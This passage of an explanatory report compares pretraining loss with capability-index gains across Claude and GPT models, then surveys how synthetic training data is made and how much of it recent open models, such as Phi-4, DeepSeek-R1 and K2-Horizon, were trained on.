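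OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If that expectation is right, a straight line through the losses understates recent progress, and the acceleration was greater than METR's figures suggest. But avoidable prediction error isn't a measure of capability. An essay on measuring AI progress, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't change in proportion to it.

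Loss may also become a less trustworthy measure if governments or companies base limits on it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warns that developers could then manipulate it, IT之家 reports. For example, a developer could keep its model's loss above a limit by choosing a training mix that makes the model do poorly on the test text but well on everything else. The figures published so far predate any such limit, so they don't have this problem.

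### Higher scores at the same loss

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss falls over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their values aren't directly comparable, since developers use different test texts, tokenizers and training mixes.

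He objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, he compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses the figures IT之家 reported from his article.

| Earlier model | Later model | Change in loss | Change in index | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost none | 130 to 140 | 8 months |
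| GPT-4o | o1 | Almost none | 127 to 142.5 | 7 months |
| GPT-4o | o3 | Down 0.002 | 127 to 149 | 11 months |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Down 0.028 | 127 to 137 | 9 months |

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Kaplan calls Claude 3.6 Sonnet came between the two Claude models in the table. It had nearly the same loss and scored 133.

The Claude models gained ten points in eight months, or about 15 points a year, with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. This matches the rate at which Epoch AI found the frontier rising after April 2024. OpenAI's models rose faster, by 22 points in 11 months. Progress in this period therefore came almost entirely from what developers did after pretraining and letting models work longer on each question.

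OpenAI improved GPT-4.5's pretraining but didn't train the model to reason at length. GPT-4.5 scored a substantial ten points higher than GPT-4o, but o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 even though o3's pretraining loss was worse.

The same pattern continued into 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase puts GPT-5.5's loss close to GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on Epoch's index, about 24 points above GPT-4.5's score on Anthropic's version of the index. Some of that difference comes from the extra compute Pro mode uses for each answer. Still, 14 months of progress at nearly constant loss brought a larger gain than GPT-4.5's better pretraining did.

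Developers didn't all make this change at the same time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, nostalgebraist separates the Epoch index by company and finds that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations, with Anthropic adopting it later. For OpenAI, the loss figures fit this explanation well, because its scores rose faster while its loss was flat.

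#### Why the gains don't add up neatly

The comparisons above can't be used to divide capability growth into a pretraining share and a post-training share, because the effect of each stage depends on the other. OpenAI holds that pretraining creates abilities and later training brings them out. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing, and reinforcement learning then made that ability much stronger. The same reinforcement learning might have achieved little with GPT-2. Only post-training changed between GPT-4o and o1, so in one sense o1's gain came from post-training, but it also required a base model good enough to benefit.

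The index also doesn't rise by a constant amount for each unit of loss reduction. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.9 to below 0.8, which at the same rate should alone have added about 35 points. The index rose about 19 points, from 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro to roughly 174, and some of that rise presumably came from post-training.

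Epoch's capability index shows no bend as sharp as the one in OpenAI's loss. GPT-6 Astra's score was close to Epoch's existing trend line, and only the November scores were near the top of the predicted range. Possible reasons are that the loss on OpenAI's code improved more than the models did generally, that a better base model takes time to exploit fully, or that the index compresses differences at the top. A few more releases should help show whether the effect is delayed or a measurement is misleading.

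Pretraining can also improve without lowering the loss. If a developer reaches last year's loss with a tenth of last year's compute, the new model is much cheaper to train and probably cheaper to run. A cheaper base model also makes post-training cheaper, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts. OpenAI may have made improvements of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when its released models got little better at predicting code, but the figures don't measure what the models cost to make.

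### How much compute the newer models used

IT之家 reports that Kaplan said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many used far less. Anthropic therefore released models at or near the frontier in 2026, most of them probably trained with less compute than the biggest runs of 2025. Its top models, such as Fable 5, may be exceptions.

A compute budget of 10²⁶ FLOP still allows a very large model. The 6 × N × D approximation and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter give about 900 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens.

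The figure suggests that much of the recent progress came from using compute better. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in a personal capacity in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development, compared with increases in total compute. Such gains can come from post-training or from better model designs, training methods, or training data.

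Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data and model design in pretraining alone. They took publicly known training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while the newer recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. Better data therefore contributed about three times as much as better model design at small scale, but the largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶, so the proportions could be quite different at the frontier.

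## What counts as synthetic data and how it is made

Developers can improve a training dataset by choosing human text more carefully or by adding text that a model wrote, but only the model-written text is synthetic.

Text counts as synthetic data if a model chose most of its wording and a developer uses it in training, whether as an example to imitate, a response to reward or a task to solve. It counts regardless of who picked the subject, whether the text is true, or whether the developer meant to include it. Developers make synthetic data in six main ways.

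| Kind | Input | Generating step | Filter | Stage it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text composed from prompts | A topic and an intended reader | A model writes a chapter, story or exercise | Removal of near-copies of test questions | Pretraining, fine-tuning |
| Rephrased text | A human document | A model rewrites it in another form | Quality check, usually on the source | Pretraining, mid-training |
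| Inferred documents | A human document | A model trained on related pairs writes a companion | Similarity threshold for the pairs | Pretraining |
| Distilled answers | Questions | Another, usually stronger, model answers | Correctness and readability | Mid-training, fine-tuning |
| Verified solutions | Questions with known answers or tests | The model itself makes many attempts | Verifier | Fine-tuning |
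| Generated tasks | Code, tools or older problems | A model writes tasks, tests or tool responses | Check that the task can be solved and scored | Reinforcement learning |

### Text composed from prompts

To train phi-1, a small model for writing Python code, Microsoft researchers had GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, 2023). They pretrained phi-1 on the textbooks and 6 billion tokens of human-written code, then fine-tuned it on the exercises.

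The main difficulty was getting varied text. A model asked repeatedly for a coding textbook produces much the same book, because it favours the most probable wording. The team therefore varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook, and the name of the function in each exercise. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes using 20,000 topics to generate roughly 20 billion tokens about science, daily life and common sense for the next model, phi-1.5. The prompts also included samples of web text to add variety.

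Cosmopedia, an open dataset in the same style, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral, according to DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). Another way to get variety is to start each text from keywords drawn at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025).

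With this method, the generator supplies the facts, so it must be a large, knowledgeable model, and its mistakes end up in the textbook. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), NVIDIA researcher Tramel adds that nobody can list everything a model should know. Later Phi models went back to including ordinary web text. Researchers still develop synthetic textbooks but now rely less on the generator's memory. For example, the pipeline in *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) retrieves material from a searchable corpus.

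### Rephrased web text

Rephrasing takes facts from an existing document and uses a model only to reword them. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, passages from a large web dataset and prompted it to rewrite them in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and difficult, or question-and-answer. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when rewriting longer ones. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, because a model trained only on text without typing errors may respond poorly to users who make them.

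Later methods mostly changed the instructions and the choice of sources. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a model turn web pages into tutorials, tables, FAQs and math word problems. By default, they used only pages that a classifier had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. REWIRE instead rewrites mediocre pages that such a filter would discard. DatologyAI's BeyondWeb rewrites selected web pages into forms that are rare online. The company found that only 2.7% of web data is conversational, although chat is a major use of the finished models.

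The table below shows how this works, using a short encyclopedia paragraph composed for the purpose.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Halley's Comet returns about every 76 years. In 1705 Edmond Halley argued that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object, and predicted its return in 1758. Observers saw it that December, nearly 17 years after his death. |
| Question set | Which comets did Halley identify as one? Those of 1531, 1607 and 1682. How far ahead did he predict the next return? By 53 years, from 1705 to 1758. |
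| Dialogue | "How could he know it was one comet?" asked the pupil. "The dates were 75 or 76 years apart," said the teacher, "and the orbits were almost the same." |
| Summary | Edmond Halley correctly predicted the 1758 return of the comet now named after him. |

Training on all four versions exposes a model to the same discovery in different words, rather than to one sentence repeated four times. The question set also states a result, 53 years, that the original leaves the reader to work out. The dialogue adds that the orbits are similar, which is true but isn't in the source paragraph. The generator supplied that fact from what it learned in training, and it could have supplied something false in the same way. A strict check against the source would reject such an addition whether it was true or false.

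The summary has the opposite problem, because it leaves out most of the dates. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source dataset averaged 1,243, so the rewrites probably lost some detail. The researchers made several rewrites of each document and also kept the original in the training mix.

### New documents inferred from related ones

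Web documents are often related. A research paper may have a program that implements it, and a novel may have reviews and a film script. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these relationships to generate documents in three steps.

1. They represent each document as a list of numbers and pair documents whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
2. They take a model already pretrained on the corpus and train it further to predict the second document of a pair, d₂, from the first, d₁. This gives them a synthesizer.
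3. They draw documents at random from the corpus and have the synthesizer write a companion for each.

One document can have several partners, so the synthesizer learns a range of possible partners for it. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues produced 75 billion tokens of new text from a corpus of 10 billion.

They explain the method by assuming that related documents share a hidden concept, c. The probability of a companion is then

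p(d₂ | d₁) = Σ p(d₂ | c) × p(c | d₁),

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. In effect, the synthesizer infers what the first document is about and then writes something else on the same subject. Its output therefore differs from the source much more than a paraphrase does. But the similarity threshold only controls which pairs the synthesizer learns from, and doesn't test whether a new document is true.

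### Distilled answers: DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese developer DeepSeek made reasoning data and used it to train other models. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

1. **Reinforcement learning without examples.** The model attempted each question 16 times and received rewards for correct final answers and for following the required format. The result, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start. But its working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.
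2. **A small set of readable examples.** R1-Zero attempted thousands of new problems, and the team kept answers that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3, the chat version of the base model, tidied the working, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on these examples.
3. **More reinforcement learning**, now with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
4. **A large set of examples.** The team sampled several answers to each prompt from the improved model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. DeepSeek-V3 judged some answers by comparing them with a reference. The team also removed working with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
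5. **The final model.** They fine-tuned the base model again, on all 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. This produced R1.

The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens. About three quarters of the examples are mathematics or code.

DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, without reinforcement learning. To see whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, the team also gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model of the same size reached 72.6%. R1 scored 79.8%.

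This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek puts the training after pretraining at 147,000 GPU-hours, of which only 5,000 went to creating the fine-tuning data. Creating the examples took so little compute because training R1-Zero and the later reinforcement learning had already developed the ability to write them.

Distillation also transferred some abilities better than others. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 33.8%, well below GPT-4o's 49.9%. The student seems to have learned a way of solving mathematics problems from long worked solutions, but such a small model couldn't gain broad scientific knowledge from them.

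The same examples can be distilled data for one model and self-generated data for another. These examples were distilled data for the Qwen and Llama models, because a different, stronger model wrote them. Most of them were also self-generated data for R1, because an earlier version built on the same base model wrote the reasoning answers.

### Solutions kept by a verifier

Step 4 above is an example of *rejection sampling*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a verifier discards the failures. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes k independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is

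1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81.5%. On average, 1.6 attempts succeed. The developer keeps a successful attempt and fine-tunes the model on it, so the model trains on a correct solution to a problem it usually gets wrong. If this raises the success rate, the next round can include harder problems.

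The method works only if the model sometimes solves the problem. At a success rate of 1%, 16 attempts produce a correct solution only 15% of the time. The formula also must be applied to the success rate on an individual problem, not an average across problems. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 10%, but extra attempts won't increase the number it solves.

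A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data includes 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, and a verifier that checks only the chosen option would accept whatever reasoning accompanied the correct guess. A correct answer that is hard to guess, such as a number or a program that passes many tests, is much stronger evidence that the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the data because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

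### Generated tasks and environments

In the methods above, people usually wrote the problems, but a model can write those too, as well as the tests used to check solutions. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that don't publish their tests, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that produce test inputs. The team used correct submissions to find and remove invalid tests, then chose tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

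Agents need an *environment*, software they can act in, such as a code repository with tests or a set of online tools. Vintage Data reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax trained its M2.1 model on 100,000 programming environments. MiniMax's system finds suitable problems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and uses models to rate their difficulty. It makes the easy ones harder and uses failed attempts to decide what to generate next. The open dataset Toucan instead contains 1.5 million sequences of actions that agents took with real tools on nearly 500 servers.

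Ordinary programs can also generate huge numbers of problems. For Seed-Prover, a system that proves mathematical theorems, a search program found more than 230 million different geometry problems in just over a week. Vintage Data counts these as synthetic. By the definition used here, only the model's attempts to solve the problems are synthetic, because no trained model wrote the problems themselves.

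### Hard cases

**Machine translation** produces synthetic text. The content comes from a person, but the model chooses every word, as it does in rephrasing. The same applies to computer code. Tramel's examples of synthetic data include a C++ function that a model converted from human-written Python.

**Human text selected by a model** is not synthetic, because the classifier accepts or rejects a page without changing its wording. For phi-1, GPT-4 rated the educational value of about 100,000 code samples, and a classifier trained on those ratings chose the 6 billion tokens of human code. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* calls that code the only non-synthetic part of phi-1.5's data, and Niklaus and colleagues also list classifier-selected web pages as non-synthetic. Some later accounts overlook this distinction. Tramel's slides give phi-1 about 7 billion synthetic tokens, roughly six times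 the actual amount. Vintage Data describes phi-1.5 as trained only on synthetic data, but human code made up more than a fifth of its training data.

**Reinforcement-learning attempts that are scored but not saved** count as synthetic data because the model writes them and training adjusts its parameters in response. They are easy to overlook because they don't appear in any dataset. R1-Zero trained on 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, more than six times the number of examples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning set. These attempts are best counted separately from stored data, since training also uses the bad ones, by making them less likely.

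**AI text scraped from the web by accident** is also synthetic. Developers can only estimate how much of it their data contains, although they can report exactly how much synthetic data they added deliberately. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it also noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so its claim is correct only for data it added deliberately.

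**Human text edited by a model** counts as human or synthetic depending on how much the model changed. A 1,000-word article is still human if a model corrects 20 words, but synthetic if it rewrites every sentence. Any cutoff in between is partly arbitrary, and moving it could change the reported total considerably. Some cleaning methods have the model choose edits, such as deleting a line, instead of writing out a new version. Text that has only had lines deleted is still human. *RePro* (2025), a study of rephrasing, leaves ProX out of its cost comparison because ProX chooses edits in this way.

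People can also edit text that a model wrote. DeepSeek's annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, and a model then imitated their versions to produce more. The annotators' versions are a mixture of human and model writing, and the imitations are synthetic.

### Where new information can come from

Useful synthetic data adds to what a model already knows by drawing on source text, a stronger teacher model, a verifier or additional compute. A model trained on an unfiltered sample of its own writing would learn little, because the sample would only recombine what the model already knows.

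In rephrasing, the source text supplies the facts. Maini and colleagues note that their method doesn't use the rewriting model as a store of knowledge, which is why a small model is enough. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from generators larger than a billion parameters, except with one complicated prompt, which is consistent with most of the information coming from the source text. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining also takes its information from the corpus, but from links between documents that ordinary pretraining doesn't use.

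**A stronger teacher** can supply knowledge and methods that the student lacks. In one NVIDIA pipeline that Tramel describes, a model writes a question inspired by a science passage. A second model then answers it without seeing the passage, so the answer has to come from that model's own knowledge and reasoning.

The teacher's ability normally limits what the student can learn through distillation. Yang and colleagues note that students' gains quickly level off near the teacher's performance. Phi-1 is a possible exception, scoring 50.6% on HumanEval, a Python benchmark, against 47% for its teacher, GPT-3.5. But the difference is about six of the test's 164 problems, and phi-1 had also learned from human code, so the result is weak evidence that a student can overtake its teacher through distillation alone.

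**A verifier** adds outside information about which of the model's attempts are correct. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a pass provides about 3.3 bits of information (log₂(1/0.1)), as much as picking one option out of ten. The accepted solution may be thousands of tokens long, so nearly all of its content comes from the model. The verifier's contribution is small but reliable, and repeating it over many problems can make a model better than any teacher.

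A verifier can improve a model that has no reasoning model to learn from. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold without worked solutions to imitate, but its base model had already been trained on some answers by OpenAI's models from the web. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. This gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's, which started from a stronger base model.

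**Extra compute** can't supply a fact about the world that is missing from both the source and the model, but it can make implicit results explicit. The 53 years in the Halley example are a simple case, and a long mathematical solution is a harder one. A model that needs 16 attempts or 10,000 tokens to reach a result can learn from its success to reach similar results with fewer attempts or tokens.

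This work adds to the cost of training. Tramel adds a term for it to the usual approximation for training compute:

C = 6 × N × D + 2 × G × S,

where G is the number of parameters in the generator and S is the number of tokens it writes. Writing a token takes a third as much compute per parameter as training on one, because the generator's parameters don't change. For example, 1.9 trillion tokens from a 12-billion-parameter generator cost about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens costs about 3.0 × 10²³, so generating the text adds 15%.

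A fair test of rephrasing should therefore give the same total compute to a model trained only on human text. *RePro* did this by training a comparison model for four passes on the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion, which used as much compute as rephrasing and training together. The model trained with rephrased text still did better in all five task categories, so the extra compute alone didn't explain its advantage.

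## How much synthetic data the leading models are trained on

Developers of open models report that synthetic text makes up anywhere from none to more than half of their pretraining data. No such figure appears to be public for the leading closed models. The published figures are hard to compare because "40% synthetic" can describe the text a developer generated, the text a model trained on counting repeats, or a single stage of training.

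### One model, several shares

Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is the best-known early case of training on synthetic data. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the full data mix for the model's pretraining, which covered about 10 trillion tokens.

| Source | Distinct tokens | Average passes | Share of tokens trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
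| Filtered web pages | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 | 15% |
| Rewritten web pages | 290 billion | 5.2 | 15% |
| Other synthetic text | 290 billion | 13.8 | 40% |
| Code, partly synthetic | 820 billion | 2.4 | 20% |
| Academic papers, books, forums | 580 billion | 1.7 | 10% |

The last column follows from the two before it:

share = distinct tokens × passes / total tokens trained on.

For the third row, the synthetic share is 290 billion × 13.8 / 10 trillion, or 40%, which is the figure people usually quote. It leaves out rewritten web pages, which Abdin and colleagues consider synthetic data but list separately. Including them raises the share to 55%, and the true figure is higher because models also generated an unspecified part of the code.

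Repetition accounts for most of that 55%. Phi-4 was trained about once on a typical web page but almost 14 times on each text in the third row. If every text counts only once, the two synthetic rows make up 18% of the mix, and the third row alone makes up 9%.

Tramel's lecture describes Phi-4 as about 40% synthetic, "~400B tokens", but 40% of the 10 trillion training tokens is 4 trillion, and 400 billion is only 4%. The 400 billion is the report's count of generated text before repetition. It doesn't match either synthetic row, probably because the report groups the data differently there.

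After pretraining, the team fine-tuned Phi-4 on about 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in pretraining. Models wrote most or all of the responses in the fine-tuning data, generating several for each prompt, and a process based on a language model picked the best. Synthetic text makes up 4% of Phi-4's training data by one count and at least 55% by another.

The share of tokens trained on is the best of these counts for judging how much synthetic text influenced a model, although repeated passes over the same text presumably teach it less than the first. The number of distinct tokens is a better measure of how much text the developer had to generate. A mostly synthetic dataset can still be small. According to the figures in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, phi-1.5's had only about 27 billion tokens.

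### Open models with trillions of synthetic tokens

By 2026 some developers were generating about twenty times as much text as Microsoft had generated for Phi-4. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of them trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion (45%) were synthetic.

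The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, trained on only 15.1 trillion tokens. Its synthetic share should also be about 45%, because the team adjusted the second half of its training so that its overall mix matched that of the other four models. Dividing 10 trillion by 15.1 trillion gives 66%, which would overstate the share.

That figure probably leaves out some rephrased text. The team based its final mix on a candidate in which 44.8% of the tokens came from four categories of mostly generated material: code reasoning, mathematical reasoning, instruction data, and texts written to show behaviours such as planning. That share of 22 trillion tokens is 9.9 trillion, almost exactly the reported 10 trillion. But the web category also included rewritten pages and generated question-and-answer pairs from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets. If the reported figure doesn't cover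 those, the synthetic share is above 45%, even though the team calls the mix "web-heavy".

In the mathematics data, a large amount of synthetic text came from very little human material. The team started with about 250 million problems, more than 80% of them generated by ordinary programs. Models then used these problems to produce about 3.3 trillion tokens of solutions, study guides and dialogues, or roughly 13,000 tokens per problem.

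*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee AI. DatologyAI, which supplied the pretraining data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. The full mix had 20 trillion tokens, and Trinity Large trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. The synthetic share was about 40% if every generated token entered the mix exactly once, but the developers may have repeated some of the text or left some out.

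The synthetic share in one phase of training can be much higher than the average. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company Upstage, reports that the synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of pretraining. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens for a pretraining set of about 19.7 trillion. If it used each synthetic token once, the average across all of pretraining was 23%.

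Two other Korean reports describe training on synthetic text. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SKT pretrained its model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, including new synthetic data from its own models and stronger open ones. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, with a proportion of synthetic questions and answers that increased as training went on. According to the same report, that text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers compared, so token counts from different developers can differ by a fifth for the same amount of text.

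### What the best-known open developers disclose

The Chinese developers of several leading open models have said more about using synthetic data than about how much they use. Vintage Data quotes Moonshot AI calling synthetic data generation "a key advancement" in Kimi K2's pretraining data over its predecessor's. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a pretraining total of 15.5 trillion tokens and highlights a large-scale pipeline for synthesizing agent data in post-training. Kimi's (2026) launch post for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, credits "refined training and data recipes", which could mean more synthetic text or just better filtering.

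*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, containing mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". The list doesn't mention synthetic text, but these categories could include it. DeepSeek also added agent data in mid-training, and models probably wrote much of it, since people rarely write down long sequences of tool use. DeepSeek said it added no synthetic data to the corpus for V3-Base, but this may not be true of V4, which uses a larger, rebuilt corpus.

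Tramel gives the amount of synthetic text used to train Alibaba's Qwen 3 only as "trillions" of tokens. The model's pretraining corpus had about 36 trillion tokens, so two trillion synthetic tokens would be about 6% of it and nine trillion would be 25%.

NVIDIA publishes datasets that other developers also use. Its Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30%) are synthetic. The K2-Horizon team prepared 5.6 trillion tokens of web data from newer editions, including 4.1 trillion (about 73%) from parts that *K2-Horizon* lists as synthetic or as generated question-and-answer pairs. The team chose which parts to take, so the proportion in the full editions may be different. Both figures describe available text, not what any model trained on.

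The table brings together the pretraining and mid-training disclosures that include an amount, or a statement that there was none.

| Developer and model | Date | Stage | Synthetic data | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | December 2024 | Pretraining | 40% of 10 trillion tokens, or at least 55% with rewritten pages | Technical report |
| DeepSeek, V3-Base | December 2024 | Pretraining | None added deliberately | Technical report |
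| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2025 | Pretraining | "Trillions" of tokens | Lecture by an outsider |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | Pretraining | None by design | Technical report |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | Mid-training | About half of 100 billion tokens | Technical report |
| Upstage, Solar Open | January 2026 | Pretraining | 4.5 trillion tokens generated; up to 64% in later phases | Technical report |
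| Arcee AI, Trinity Large | February 2026 | Pretraining | Over 8 trillion tokens generated for a mix of 20 trillion | Technical report |
| Institute of Foundation Models, K2-Horizon (four models) | November 2026 | Pretraining | About 10 trillion of 22 trillion tokens | Technical report |

These shares can't be averaged into an estimate for the field. A developer with a large synthetic pipeline has a reason to advertise it, and DatologyAI sells data curation. Olmo 3 also shows that a capable model doesn't need synthetic text in the main pretraining stage.

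At the other extreme, a few small models were trained almost entirely on synthetic data. *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn* (Langlais, 2025) describes SYNTH, a set of about 100 billion tokens that Langlais's company, Pleias, generated from some 50,000 Wikipedia articles. One of the models trained on it has around 300 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model.

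### Post-training and compute

Post-training relies more heavily on synthetic data than pretraining does, but uses far fewer tokens. The K2-Horizon team fine-tuned its largest model on 330 billion tokens, about 40 times as many as Microsoft used for Phi-4. The team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write both tasks and the agents' step-by-step work. Even so, fine-tuning accounted for only about 2% of the model's training tokens.

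Other developers describe using model-written material at this stage. Moonshot AI used both real and synthetic environments in the joint reinforcement-learning stage for Kimi K2. Vintage Data quotes the developers of GLM-4.5, another Chinese model, as saying they used "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories".

The synthetic share can also be measured by compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, and post-training its base model to produce DeepSeek-R1 took another 147,000, or about 5% of the combined total. Models wrote nearly all of the answers used in R1's post-training, so R1 was about 5% synthetic by compute, not counting any unlabelled AI text in its web data.

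Compute spent on generating text has to be counted separately from compute spent on training with it. The approximation from the previous section, 2 × parameters × tokens written, gives a rough figure for K2-Horizon's mathematics data:

- Qwen3-32B wrote about 800 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions, at a cost of about 5.1 × 10²² FLOP.
- GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, wrote 424 billion tokens of similar material for about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, because it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

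Qwen produced less than twice as much text but used about twelve times as much compute. If GPT-OSS-120B had written all 10 trillion synthetic tokens, generation would have taken about 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining the four models that shared the corpus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can therefore generate almost half of a corpus with less than 2% as much compute as it uses for pretraining, if it chooses an efficient generator and trains several models on the text. The estimate leaves out the compute for reading prompts and for generating text the team later discarded, so the actual figure was somewhat higher.

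### What can be inferred about closed models

Developers of closed models have confirmed that they use generated data, but have not said how much. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, who had worked on Phi-4 at Microsoft before joining OpenAI, said that OpenAI had used earlier models to create training data for the new one. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists data generated internally among the model's training sources, which could include text written by employees as well as by models.

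OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning, largely from their own attempts at problems. Model-written material must therefore make up a large part of these models' post-training, whether or not the companies disclose it. The same can't be inferred about pretraining, where a developer can choose to use no synthetic text.

Langlais claims that the big laboratories "never communicate over the datasets". Given the statements above, this is too strong, but it is close to true of how much synthetic data they use. In his later essay for Vintage Data, he writes that heavy use of synthetic data in current models is "either confirmed, tacitly suggested or rumored", but he doesn't say which of these very different grades of evidence applies to which company. Tramel goes further, concluding that synthetic pretraining "is the way frontier models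 are built". His documented examples are mostly open models and public datasets, so they support that conclusion only indirectly.

The open models also took much less compute to train. By the usual approximation, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. The best share of synthetic data may depend on model scale. The K2-Horizon team compared three candidate mixes, and the one that scored highest in small test runs was 62% synthetic by the four categories above. But the team forecast that the 45% mix would do better in larger models, so it chose that one.

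The comparison covers three mixes at one institution, and the categories differ in much more than who wrote the text, so it doesn't establish that bigger models generally use less synthetic text. A frontier developer may also have better generators, or more licensed human text to use instead. The synthetic share of a leading closed model's training data could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to well over half.

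### What disclosure laws require

Two laws require developers to disclose some information about synthetic data. One is the EU's AI Act, whose Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. Providers use the European Commission's template for the summary to state whether they generated synthetic data for training, or had others generate it, and which models were used.

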